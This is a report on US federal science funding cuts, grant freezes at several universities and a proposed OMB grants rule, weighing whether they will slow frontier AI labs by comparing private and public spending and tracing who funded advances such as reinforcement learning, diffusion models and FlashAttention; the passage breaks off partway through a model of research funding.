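Congress wrote its FY2026 protections for overhead payments into the text of the law, which it did not do for the 5 percent floor for NSF's directorates. Section 542 of the act that funds NSF requires the agency to apply negotiated overhead rates as it did in FY2024 and forbids it to spend money developing changes to them. APLU's *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), a compilation by the association of public research universities, lists similar clauses for NIH and the Energy and Defense Departments. The House committee's FY2027 bills repeat the clauses for NSF and Energy.

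These bans cover one year's funding, although stopgap laws normally carry such conditions forward. The annual defense policy law contains a more durable ban, which stops the defense secretary from changing overhead rates until the department has worked with universities on a new model that lowers the rate for every institution and still pays legitimate costs. Congress was evidently willing to let overhead rates fall, as long as universities helped design the change.

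Ten national associations, calling themselves the Joint Associations Group, drew up the universities' proposal, the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model. Their *FAIR Executive Summary* (Joint Associations Group, 2025) criticises the present system for applying one negotiated rate to research with very different needs. Under FAIR, universities would charge many shared costs directly to projects, in three categories, so that sponsors could see what they were paying for. A theorist would presumably carry lower facilities costs than a group that runs a large computing cluster. The cluster's power bill would be easier to justify as a cost of the research than as part of a 60 percent rate.

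FAIR is meant to recover the actual cost of research, so it would not necessarily save the government money. Its backers want Congress to enact it through the FY2027 appropriation that covers the White House budget office, OMB, with a two-year transition. In FY2026 Congress said only that the model deserved further consideration, and told OMB to discuss it with the appropriations committees. By December 2025 OMB was working on an alternative, according to *FAIR Model Prepared for Congressional Review as OMB Develops Alternative Proposal* (Randolph, 2025). The administration has not abandoned the 15 percent cap, which FABBS found again in the president's FY2027 budget request.

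### Harvard and UCLA

The freezes at single universities began as disputes over civil rights law. The administration accused Harvard of failing to protect Jewish students from antisemitism and, in April 2025, froze about $2.2 billion in grants to the university after it refused demands to change its governance, hiring and admissions. NSF then cancelled about three quarters of its research grants at Harvard, according to *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026). The American Educational Research Association's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) put the number at nearly 200, more than a tenth of all the awards NSF terminated that spring.

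Harvard sued, and in September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled the terminations illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against the university for protected speech and skipped the steps that civil rights law requires before an agency withdraws funding. The ruling permanently barred the agencies from taking similar action against Harvard. The government appealed on 18 December (*Notice of Appeal*, U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2025).

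In late July and early August 2025, NSF, NIH and the Energy Department suspended grants to UCLA that its chancellor, Julio Frenk, valued at $584 million. About 300 of the grants, worth $108 million, came from NSF. These included funding for Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, and for the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, which brings mathematicians together with researchers from other fields, such as machine learning.

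University of California researchers had already sued over earlier grant terminations, in *Thakur v. Trump*. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered agencies to restore grants they had cancelled with form letters that gave no reasons specific to the project. On 12 August Lin ruled that NSF's suspensions at UCLA violated that order, because an indefinite suspension has the same effect as a termination. NSF restored the grants, and in September Lin extended the protection to UCLA's NIH money. The administration had meanwhile demanded more than $1 billion to settle its complaints against the university. In November Lin barred the administration from using funding cuts to force the university to pay.

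Mathematicians at UCLA lost access to NSF money for about two weeks, while many Harvard researchers waited months for their funding to return. Other universities made deals with the administration to recover their funds rather than wait for a judge to rule.

### Suspensions and holds in 2026

NSF's actions against particular universities in 2026 have been smaller and less public. In April it suspended 18 awards at Berkeley, across many subjects and several directorates. The agency alleged that researchers had not adequately disclosed foreign funding. Ross reports that the researchers were baffled because they had received none. NSF had already terminated two of the 18 awards in 2025 and restored them under the *Thakur* order. Ross regards the suspensions as a new way to target a university system whose faculty had beaten the government in court. The two previously terminated awards are consistent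 with that view, but two out of 18 is not much evidence of a motive.

On 9 April 2026 NSF's award office also froze new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale, according to internal documents that Garisto obtained. Researchers there could still spend their existing grants. But the office had stalled 33 proposals from the four universities and their collaborators after reviewers, programme officers and agency leaders had approved them. The proposals had waited an average of 91 days, compared with the office's normal ten. About 85 percent were in mathematics, the physical sciences and engineering, and several concerned quantum information science.

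By late May the four universities had received 13 new NSF grants in FY2026, or 6 percent of the 218 they received in all of 2024. NSF was slow to make awards everywhere that year, but slower at these four. Five weeks later, the agency as a whole had made 20 percent as many awards as in all of FY2024.

NSF declined to comment, and the White House denied acting against the four universities. NSF staff told Garisto that the agency normally uses such a hold only in extreme situations, such as when a university closes or fails an audit. Legal scholars thought the hold might breach the Harvard ruling. On 28 May, NSF removed the note from its database for Duke, Harvard and Yale and released a few of the grants.

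These numbers are too small to explain much of the national fall in awards. But at these universities, an excellent review no longer guarantees that a research group will receive its money. Suspensions and holds are also harder to fight than terminations, because courts generally review only final decisions by agencies, and the researchers whose proposals NSF was holding did not know about the holds until Garisto contacted them.

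### The rule that OMB wants to finish

The grants rule that OMB proposed on 29 May 2026 would affect both overheads and the treatment of individual universities. Political appointees would review discretionary awards before agencies issued them, treat peer review as advice, and favour institutions with lower indirect-cost rates, according to Ropes & Gray's *OMB Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Universities would keep their negotiated rates, but a high rate would become a disadvantage. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises universities, objects that this penalises them for costs the government has already accepted as real.

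The rule would also give agencies broader powers to terminate awards and a new power to suspend them, which would probably give actions like the one at Berkeley a stronger legal basis.

*AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reports that several agencies have tried to adopt parts of the rule on their own while the stopgap law blocks it, and that a coalition of more than 100 organizations complained to Congress about this in November. NSF was one of these agencies, but after reading thousands of comments it dropped the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (AIBS, 2026). AIBS, an association of biologists, wants Congress to extend the block and apply it to other agencies. If the block lapses on 11 December, OMB will have about three weeks to issue the rule before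 Democrats take control of Congress. OMB is supposed to answer the comments on its proposal first, and it received at least 164,000. Knott expects a legal challenge to any final version.

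## The view that privately funded progress will not slow

None of these cuts, freezes and rules touches the budget of a frontier lab. A common view is therefore that they will make no noticeable difference to how fast the most capable AI systems improve. The argument has four premises:

1. Progress at the frontier comes from computing power and from research inside companies.
2. Companies pay for both.
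3. What the companies need from universities is already trained or published, or they can buy it.
4. The years that decide how far AI advances will come before a smaller PhD intake could have an effect.

If all four hold, the cuts will barely slow frontier AI progress. Someone who accepts this conclusion about speed can still oppose the cuts for the sake of other sciences, or because universities do research on AI's weaknesses that companies might neglect.

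### Who holds it

Few people defend all four premises in print. Forecasters more often build the view into their methods. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, bases the pace of progress on the leading companies' computing power and on how much of their research AI takes over. Federal grants are not among its main inputs. *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases from the research group Epoch AI, similarly covers the companies' revenue, funding, staff and computing power. A forecaster may consider public science important but leave it out because it changes too slowly to matter over the next few years, which is roughly what premise 4 asserts.

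Among the labs, Anthropic comes close to premise 4 in the prospectus for its share offering. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed review of the prospectus by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems improve their own successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

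Academics accept much of premise 1. Tech Brew (2025) quoted a Stanford University publication as saying that "no university in the world can build a frontier AI system" to match industry's. The Trump administration has defended its cuts on grounds that do not depend on who pays for AI. According to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025), it said the cuts were aimed at waste and needed because of the national debt.

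### Private and public money compared

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts this at nearly three times the level of two years ago and attributes the increase to AI infrastructure. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, or about NSF's annual appropriation every four days.

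However, much of that money does not pay for frontier research. The companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon builds warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and they used part of that share to serve customers.

The labs' research budgets are a fairer comparison. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, almost five times what all American universities spent on computing research in FY2024. The OpenAI figure comes from audited figures obtained by the *Financial Times* and relayed by the Chinese finance site 金融界 in *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, slightly more than the universities' total. In the first half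 of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, most of it for research and development, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Anthropic therefore spent more on computing for research in those six months than the universities spent on all their computing research in FY2024.

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised about $81 billion, roughly nine times NSF's annual budget, before the underwriters bought extra shares. Anthropic (2026) reported total proceeds of $119.5 billion, including those extra shares and a private sale to seven technology companies. A small part of the total went to existing shareholders.

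| | Amount | Multiple of NSF's FY2026 appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740bn | 83 |
| US private investment in AI, 2025 | $286bn | 33 |
| All federal research and development, FY2024 | $202bn | 23 |
| Anthropic's share offering, without extra shares | $81bn | 9 |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | $19bn | 2.2 |
| NSF, FY2026 | $8.75bn | 1 |
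| Anthropic's model training, 2025 | $4.1bn | 0.5 |
| University computing research, all sources, FY2024 | $3.96bn | 0.5 |
| CISE, FY2024 | $0.99bn | 0.1 |

The private rows overlap because investors' money pays for research and the labs rent data centres that the technology companies build. The private investment figure comes from Quartz, which took it from Stanford University's AI Index.

Public science also looks smaller when measured in dollars than in people. The labs spend much of their research money on chips and electricity, while NSF's grants go largely to people, and a PhD student costs very little by comparison. The table shows that federal money is a tiny share of frontier AI funding, but not whether the labs could do without the people trained with that money.

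### Computing power and the source of ideas

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 92 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's data. Companies and universities jointly made another five, and universities alone made one.

This count supports premise 1 less strongly than it appears to. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, and a model can qualify for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for frequent citation. Stanford made 26 notable models between 2014 and 2025 and Anthropic made 13, although Stanford has never been ahead of Anthropic in building the most capable systems. The count also records who released a model, and the ideas behind it may have come from elsewhere.

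The way the labs use their computers gives this view better support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Scaling experiments test whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a larger one. Many ideas do not, and a university group that can afford only small models cannot find out which ones do.

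The main objection is that a breakthrough may not need a large budget. Tech Policy Press argues that the next paradigm shift could come from anywhere, including a university researcher who is about to lose funding. Companies provide some evidence for this. Epoch AI points out that labs with less computing power have to be efficient, which can push them towards riskier ideas. It cites two methods from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one that saves memory and one that simplifies training by trial and error. Frontier labs may prefer proven methods because a failed experiment costs more when the training run is larger.

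People who hold this view can reply that anyone can use a published idea, and that the labs with the most computing power can test it fastest and apply it at the largest scale. DeepSeek's example shows that the richest lab does not have all the good ideas, but it is little evidence about universities, because DeepSeek is also a private company with far more computing power than most university groups.

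Critics also point to hardware. University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority* says federal agencies spent more than $1 billion on early academic work on parallel computing and AI hardware. The labs could not have bought today's chips without research of this kind. But a cut in 2026 cannot undo that spending. This history matters to premise 1 only if progress over the next few years depends on new public research in the same way.

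### Whether companies pay for research they cannot keep to themselves

Around 1960 the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained why companies, left to themselves, do less basic research than would benefit society. The company that does the research bears the whole cost, while its competitors can use many of the results.

AI research seems especially exposed to this problem. Most spending on computing goes to finding out what works, so a competitor that learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Yet the labs still spend heavily on exploration. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Its investors are clearly willing to wait for a return.

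The kind of research they are paying for is harder to establish. "Research and development" covers both speculative projects that may take ten years and small improvements to the next model, and OpenAI does not publish how much it spends on each. Axios reported that industry labs generally look for short-term impact, whereas NSF funds early-stage work that companies have little incentive to support but later apply. As an example, it cited NSF's funding in the 1990s of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

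Companies also show little interest in paying for such work at universities. They contributed $188 million to university computing research in FY2024, equal to about 1 percent of OpenAI's research budget the following year.

The labs protect their results partly by disclosing less. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and released it as open source for four. In 2020 they withheld the code about as often as they released it as open source. Stanford HAI also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on their openness, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University.

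These figures concern products, so they are only indirect evidence about basic research. A lab can keep its code secret and still publish a paper on a new method. The number of AI publications is still growing, and unrestricted open weights, which anyone can download and modify, were the second most common form of model release in 2025. Still, frontier AI development is becoming more secretive.

Secrecy partly supports premise 2, because a company has more reason to pay for research if it can keep the results to itself. Secrecy also makes labs repeat each other's failed experiments, which must slow the field somewhat, but this would have happened even without the cuts to NSF's budget. The cuts matter here only if open academic research would have filled the gap left by what companies don't publish, and how well it could have done so depends on how much computing power academics have.

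Private money could also run short. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It has given investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round that it had already scaled back (Dina, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026). In February, OpenAI told investors that its computing bill would be around $600 billion, and by July it had raised that figure to $856 billion (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

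Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Sales covered nearly all its costs, including research. But it has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which it can afford only if revenue keeps growing fast.

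So premise 2 is secure for the next year or two. If investors lost confidence after that, frontier progress would slow for reasons unrelated to federal science. Public research would then account for a larger share of the remaining progress, but federal cuts would already have weakened it.

### What the labs still need from universities

Premise 3 is easiest to defend for knowledge that already exists, since the cuts do not remove published papers or trained researchers. New papers also keep coming from other countries. China leads in the number of AI publications and in citations, and it produced 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. Researchers at American labs can read those papers as easily as ones from Berkeley, so a fall in American academic output would reduce only part of the supply of published ideas.

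Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent drop in the last year. The decline began long before the cuts, and the country still has more AI talent than any other, but the decline weakens the assumption that labs can make up for fewer American doctorates by recruiting overseas. The labs may still manage, since they hire few people compared with the size of the field and can outbid almost any other employer.

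The labs could afford to pay universities directly. CISE's entire FY2024 budget was equal to about 5 percent of OpenAI's research spending in 2025. But they have offered much less. In March 2025 OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a $50 million programme of research grants, computing funds and access to its models for 15 universities, described in JikGuard's *Trump axes AI staff and research funding, and scientists are worried*. Even if OpenAI spent it all in one year, the money would replace only about 5 percent of CISE's budget. Margaret Martonosi, a former head of CISE, told Bloomberg that alternative funding for institutions does not help "an aspiring AI expert in an arbitrary part of our country".

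The labs have a reason not to pay for PhD programmes, because their competitors could hire the graduates. Nelson and Arrow's problem with research results applies here to trained people. Terence Kealey, a biochemist who writes about the economics of science, has argued since the 1990s that public funding largely displaces private research money. If he is right, companies should spend more when the government spends less, but the historical evidence on government-funded trainees suggests that this does not hold for doctorates.

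Two kinds of evidence would do much to settle premise 3. The first is the share of the labs' recent research hires who finished an American doctorate within the last few years. If most did, the labs depend on a continuing flow of graduates, and the existing stock of researchers will not be enough for long. The second is how much companies pay universities from FY2025 onwards. A rise of several hundred million dollars above the FY2024 level would show that companies are willing to buy what the government no longer provides. If these payments stay flat while the labs' own research budgets multiply, "can be bought" is true only in the sense that companies have the money.

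### Whether the decisive years come first

Most computing PhD students who started in autumn 2026 will finish around 2032. If AI systems are doing most AI research by then, a shortage of new doctorates will matter little to the labs. Premise 4 is the most powerful of the four because someone who is confident of it can concede that the labs depend on universities in the long run and still expect no slowdown.

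This argument is also the most speculative. Anthropic's prospectus shows that one leading lab has staked its business on AI improving AI, which is evidence of the company's intentions. A company selling shares has an incentive to describe its technology as close to a great advance, though it also risks lawsuits if it misleads investors. Spending commitments are somewhat better evidence, because they cost money. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure. But a company could sensibly spend that much because it expects to sell useful products, without any view about when AI will replace its researchers.

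Critics can also object that the cuts take effect sooner than the graduation dates suggest. PhD students write papers and do internships at companies well before they finish, and a professor who loses a grant may stop a project within months. The usual reply is that this lost work is small compared with what the labs do themselves. This reply relies on premise 1, so it will not convince someone who thinks the important ideas come from outside the labs.

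If private investment dried up or an agreement slowed AI development, the decisive years would come later, and more of the doctorates lost to the cuts would have been awarded before then. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any measures to slow development to apply across the industry. Someone who expects governments to impose a slowdown therefore has less reason to dismiss the effects of a smaller PhD intake.

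The labs' hiring should be the clearest test of premise 4 before 2032. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. If AI is replacing researchers, postings for research staff should fall relative to the labs' research output, and fewer of them should require a doctorate. A fall in postings alone would be ambiguous, since a lab short of cash would also hire fewer people. If the labs are still competing for new PhDs in 2030, a shortage will be about to begin, because the students whom universities turned away in 2025 and 2026 would have been finishing their doctorates around then.

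## The view that the cuts drain what the labs will need in ten years

Many computing researchers believe that frontier labs depend on public science even though they fund their own work today. The labs hire people trained partly with public grants and build on ideas from publicly funded research, some of it decades old. On this view, the cuts will barely affect next year's models but will make those of the mid-2030s harder to build.

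### Who holds it

The Computing Research Association and five other computing organizations, which together represent more than 305,000 people, urged Congress to reject major cuts and warned that funding freezes, layoffs and proposed cuts put American leadership in AI at serious risk (Hazenbush, *Leading Computing Organizations Urge Congress to Protect U.S. Research Investments*). Before the White House dismissed it, the National Science Board published *NSF Investments Are Key to US Leadership in AI & Quantum* (2025), which credits NSF with funding early work on neural networks. The board also counted more than 6,900 doctoral dissertations in AI and quantum science that NSF funded between 2000 and 2022, or about 300 a year.

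Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, made one of the fuller public cases for this view in February 2025. They describe a "symbiotic balance" in which federal agencies pay for many risky ideas and companies develop the ones that do well. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling for decades. No company could have produced it quickly at any price.

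The neuroscientist Mark Histed, who heads a unit on neural computation at the National Institutes of Health, made a broader claim in The Guardian's *Trump cuts to science research threaten his administration's own AI action plan* (2025). He argued that AI borrows from other sciences, so cuts to neuroscience matter as well, and said that the damage might not be obvious for a year or two. He also said that everyone leading the technical side of AI has had contact with universities that federal money supports. That is probably close to true, but it is also true of almost anyone with an American degree.

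All these people work for, or speak for, institutions that receive federal money, so support from industry is more telling. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, warned that the cuts could hand America's lead in AI to rivals such as China, according to Telecomlive's *Microsoft chief scientist Eric Horvitz is among rare senior executives*, which relayed a *Financial Times* article. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning group, Google Brain, writes in *Cut Research Funding, Weaken the Nation* that grants from NSF and the defence agency DARPA let him discover the lessons about scaling that led him to propose the group.

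In a narrower version of the view, AI itself has enough money. The Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?* questions why the government should invest more in AI when technology companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on it in 2025, but objects to the administration's attacks on the rest of science.

### How the stock wears down

On this view, earlier spending built up a stock of researchers and ideas that labs can draw on for years after spending falls, so a cut looks harmless at first.

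A hypothetical field shows how long the delay can be. It has 30,000 researchers with 30-year careers, and each year 1,000 retire and 1,000 new PhDs replace them. Universities then cut their PhD intake by 30 percent. If a doctorate takes six years, the first small class graduates at the end of year six, and by the end of year ten the field has lost 1,500 researchers, or 5 percent. Even if universities restore the intake at that point, five small classes are still in training, and the loss doubles to 3,000 as they graduate over the next five years.

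Most employers would hardly notice a 5 percent loss. But a lab that mainly wants people fresh from work on the newest methods would find 30 percent fewer of them each year from year six on.

Ideas fit the comparison with a stock less well, because published papers stay available. Cuts to research reduce the number of new ideas, and a lab cannot easily notice that it lacks a method nobody invented.

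Ng argues that foreign research might not fill the gap because knowledge spreads fastest near its source, where researchers change jobs, meet for coffee and share the practical tricks that papers leave out. His main evidence is that generative AI developed around two teams in Silicon Valley, Google Brain and OpenAI. Both were private, so the example supports his point about location better than his point about public money.

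Holders of this view also think the damage would be hard to undo. Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, told Undark (2025) that discoveries take a decade or two to reach the market, and the computer scientist Daniel Larremore warned that the effects might be difficult to reverse. The Defense Department made similar cuts in an earlier period, reducing its funding for university research by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s. Gross, Sampat and Zhang found in *Retreating from Science* (2026) that universities then produced fewer PhDs and less research, and that many young scientists moved to industry.

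### Who paid for seven advances

Advocates of public funding usually cite famous successes. The acknowledgements in the original papers list who funded that work, and the record is more mixed than either side suggests.

Andrew Barto, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Richard Sutton, now at the University of Alberta in Canada, won the 2024 Turing Award for developing the foundations of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Their main papers date from the 1980s onward (ACM, 2025). In *Federal Funding of Academic Research*, published in Communications of the ACM, Barto recalls that the Air Force's research office began funding the work in 1977 and asked only for annual reports and a final report. NSF supported it later, through a division of its engineering directorate rather than its computing directorate, CISE. Although the Air Force funded the work first,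 NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* credits NSF in its opening lines.

DeepMind used reinforcement learning in AlphaGo, which beat a champion Go player in 2016. In January 2022, OpenAI used it in InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, 39 years after Barto and Sutton's first well-known paper on the subject. Companies also did much of the later work, including the algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017 and used in InstructGPT.

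ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton introduced in 2009. The paper describing it lists an NSF grant to one co-author, Kai Li, but also gifts from Google, Microsoft, Intel and Yahoo. Fei-Fei Li has said that she applied for federal grants for the project itself and did not get them.

Three years later a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin, which led much of the field to take up deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto, where Hinton's research relied largely on Canadian public money. Hinton had left the United States for Canada in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on military funding. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013 and was soon using similar networks to search photographs. Because Canada had been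 willing to support an unfashionable field, it had a group of researchers whom American companies later competed to hire.

**Diffusion models** generate images by learning to remove noise step by step. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley published the idea in 2015 and thanked the US Office of Naval Research, several private foundations and Khan Academy, an educational charity. The 2020 Berkeley paper that made the method work well acknowledges another Navy award and an NSF graduate fellowship for its first author, Jonathan Ho, who then moved to Google. In 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator built on diffusion.

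Most language models spend much of their computing time on attention, the step in which they compare the words of a text with each other. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, a method that gets the same result faster by moving much less data in and out of a chip's memory. Their paper lists support from NSF, the National Institutes of Health, the Army, the Navy and more than a dozen companies. PyTorch, a widely used software library, included the method by March 2023, and the company MosaicML trained a language model with it that spring.

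Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and Google paid for the work. OpenAI used the design for the first GPT model a year later. But the transformer relies on attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced for translation in 2014 with support from Canadian public agencies. If Ng's account is right, American grants also contributed indirectly, by leading him to propose the group where several of the transformer's inventors worked.

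In January 2020 OpenAI published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a language model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power increase. Four months later it released GPT-3, a much larger model than its predecessor. OpenAI paid for the experiments behind the formulas, but one of the lead authors, Jared Kaplan, was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University.

| Advance | First paper | Main funders | Early use in a leading system | Lag |
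|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1983 | US Air Force, later NSF | AlphaGo, 2016; InstructGPT, 2022 | 33–39 years |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Companies, NSF in part | AlexNet, 2012 | 3 years |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Canadian public agencies | Google photo search, 2013 | 1 year |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | US Navy, private foundations | DALL-E 2, 2022 | 7 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | Google | GPT, 2018 | 1 year |
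| Scaling laws | 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3, 2020 | 4 months |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | NSF, other US agencies, companies | MosaicML's MPT-7B, 2023 | 1 year |

The lags depend on which paper they are counted from. Counting from the 2014 attention paper would give the transformer a lag of four years, and counting from the 2020 diffusion paper would reduce diffusion's lag to two. Company inventions also reach products faster partly because the company that invents them can test and use them itself.

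How long research takes to reach use varies widely, and this matters for frontier timelines. Reinforcement learning is strong evidence that patient public funding matters, but a cut in 2026 to work that will pay off in the 2060s cannot delay AI in the next decade. FlashAttention went from a university to industrial use within a year, though it made existing models cheaper to train rather than introducing a new kind of AI. The claim that the cuts will soon slow the labs needs more examples like FlashAttention to support it.

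The military also funds more AI research than the debate about NSF suggests. Armed-forces research offices helped pay for reinforcement learning, diffusion models and FlashAttention. NSF provides roughly 25 percent of federal support for AI research at universities, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation*. A cut that falls mainly on NSF therefore leaves most of that support in place, though NSF supports more students per dollar.

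### What chosen successes cannot show

A list of successes leaves out the grants that led nowhere. If agencies fund thousands of projects, some will turn out to matter, and the list alone cannot show whether the agencies chose well or how many grants it took to produce each success. Lists of companies' successes have the same problem, since few people remember the architectures that Google tried and dropped before the transformer.

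A funding acknowledgement also doesn't show that the work needed the grant. Another funder might have paid, or another group might have had the same idea a year later. ImageNet went ahead although federal reviewers had turned it down. FlashAttention had so many sponsors that it might well have survived the loss of any one of them. It is harder to argue that Barto and Sutton's work would have happened without its grant, because few companies in 1977 would have paid for open-ended research on learning machines and asked only for an annual report in return.

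Ng says he "would not have discovered" the lessons about scaling without federal money. That is first-hand testimony on this question, but he cannot know how his career would have gone without the grants, and other groups were also experimenting with larger neural networks at the time.

A convincing test would compare similar researchers whose funding differed for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as applicants just above and just below a funding cut-off. The military cuts of the 1970s come closer to this than any list of inventions does, because they hit some researchers much harder than others.

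### What larger samples of papers find

Systematic samples avoid the bias towards famous papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. For 2018 to 2022, 51 percent acknowledged public or non-profit funding, 10 percent acknowledged industry funding, and the rest named no funder. At the machine-learning conferences, which are probably closest to frontier work, only 36 percent named a public or non-profit funder and 53 percent named no funder.

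Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers without a funder. But the public and non-profit group was five times as large as the industry-funded group and contained more of the very influential papers. It had 893 papers with at least 893 citations each, while the industry-funded group had 570 with at least 570.

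These shares give little information about US federal funding. The three funders that appeared most often in the study's citation network were the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and the main British and German research agencies. The "no funder" group is also hard to interpret because company employees usually have no grant to acknowledge. The transformer paper would presumably fall into that group, along with a paper by a self-funded student.

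A second sample covers work closer to today's chatbots. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, used a language model to extract details from 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind those chatbots. They could identify the type of funder for 998 of the papers. Of these, about 85 percent had government support and 29 percent had corporate support, and some had both.

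The 85 percent figure covers only the 15 percent of papers that yielded any funding details. If the rest had no government money, the government-funded share of all the papers would be about 13 percent. The extraction also missed some information. In a check of 312 papers, human readers found the number of graphics processors in 172, and the language model found it in 116.

Authors also forget or omit funders. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016) cites research in which scientists with grants from Australia's medical research council named the council in 75 percent of their papers. Together, the samples suggest that public and charitable money supports at least half of the papers at leading AI conferences worldwide, but they do not show the American government's share.

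A group's share of papers also doesn't measure its share of progress. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) found that papers by industry teams were more highly cited and more disruptive than those by academic teams, and that industry produced more state-of-the-art models.

The strongest evidence against the stock argument comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study of what made language models more efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated to the amount of computing that leading models used in 2023. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over an LSTM, the type of network that dominated before the transformer. Switching to the transformer gave a 352-fold gain, and a later correction to the balance between model size and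 training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Because such gains multiply, the researchers compared them on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes make up 88 percent of the total.

Google invented the transformer, and its subsidiary DeepMind published the correction. If a few inventions by companies produce most of the gains, losing thousands of academic papers could have little effect on frontier AI.

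But the study measures only one kind of progress, the reduction in calculations needed to train a language model to a given level. It doesn't count FlashAttention, which saves time by moving less data, and it excludes diffusion models and the reinforcement learning that companies apply after the initial training. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the 88 percent figure depends on extrapolating well beyond the sizes tested.

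A better test of the stock argument would trace who paid for each paper that frontier labs cite in their technical reports, and who paid for its authors' training. The labs' growing secrecy makes this harder.

### The "innovation winter" estimate

Even if public research matters a great deal, the damage from the cuts depends on how many researchers would have to stop doing research. Robert Brown, a former president of Boston University, tried to estimate this number in *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (February 2026). He modeled what would happen to engineering professors if university research funding fell by 40 percent, as the administration had proposed.

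Brown began with the 2024 research spending of 911 Boston University professors in science, engineering, mathematics and medicine. The average was $518,000, but the median was $212,000, because a few very large groups raised the average. Thirteen percent of the professors accounted for 54 percent of the spending, and 35 percent spent less than $100,000. Brown treats $100,000 as the minimum for an active research group, given what students and postdocs cost.

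The model assumes that success breeds success, so a professor's funding S grows or shrinks in proportion to its present size:

dS/dt = [A(S) − 1 + random noise] × S

A(S) = ν × [λ + ε / (1 + S/K)] + C/S

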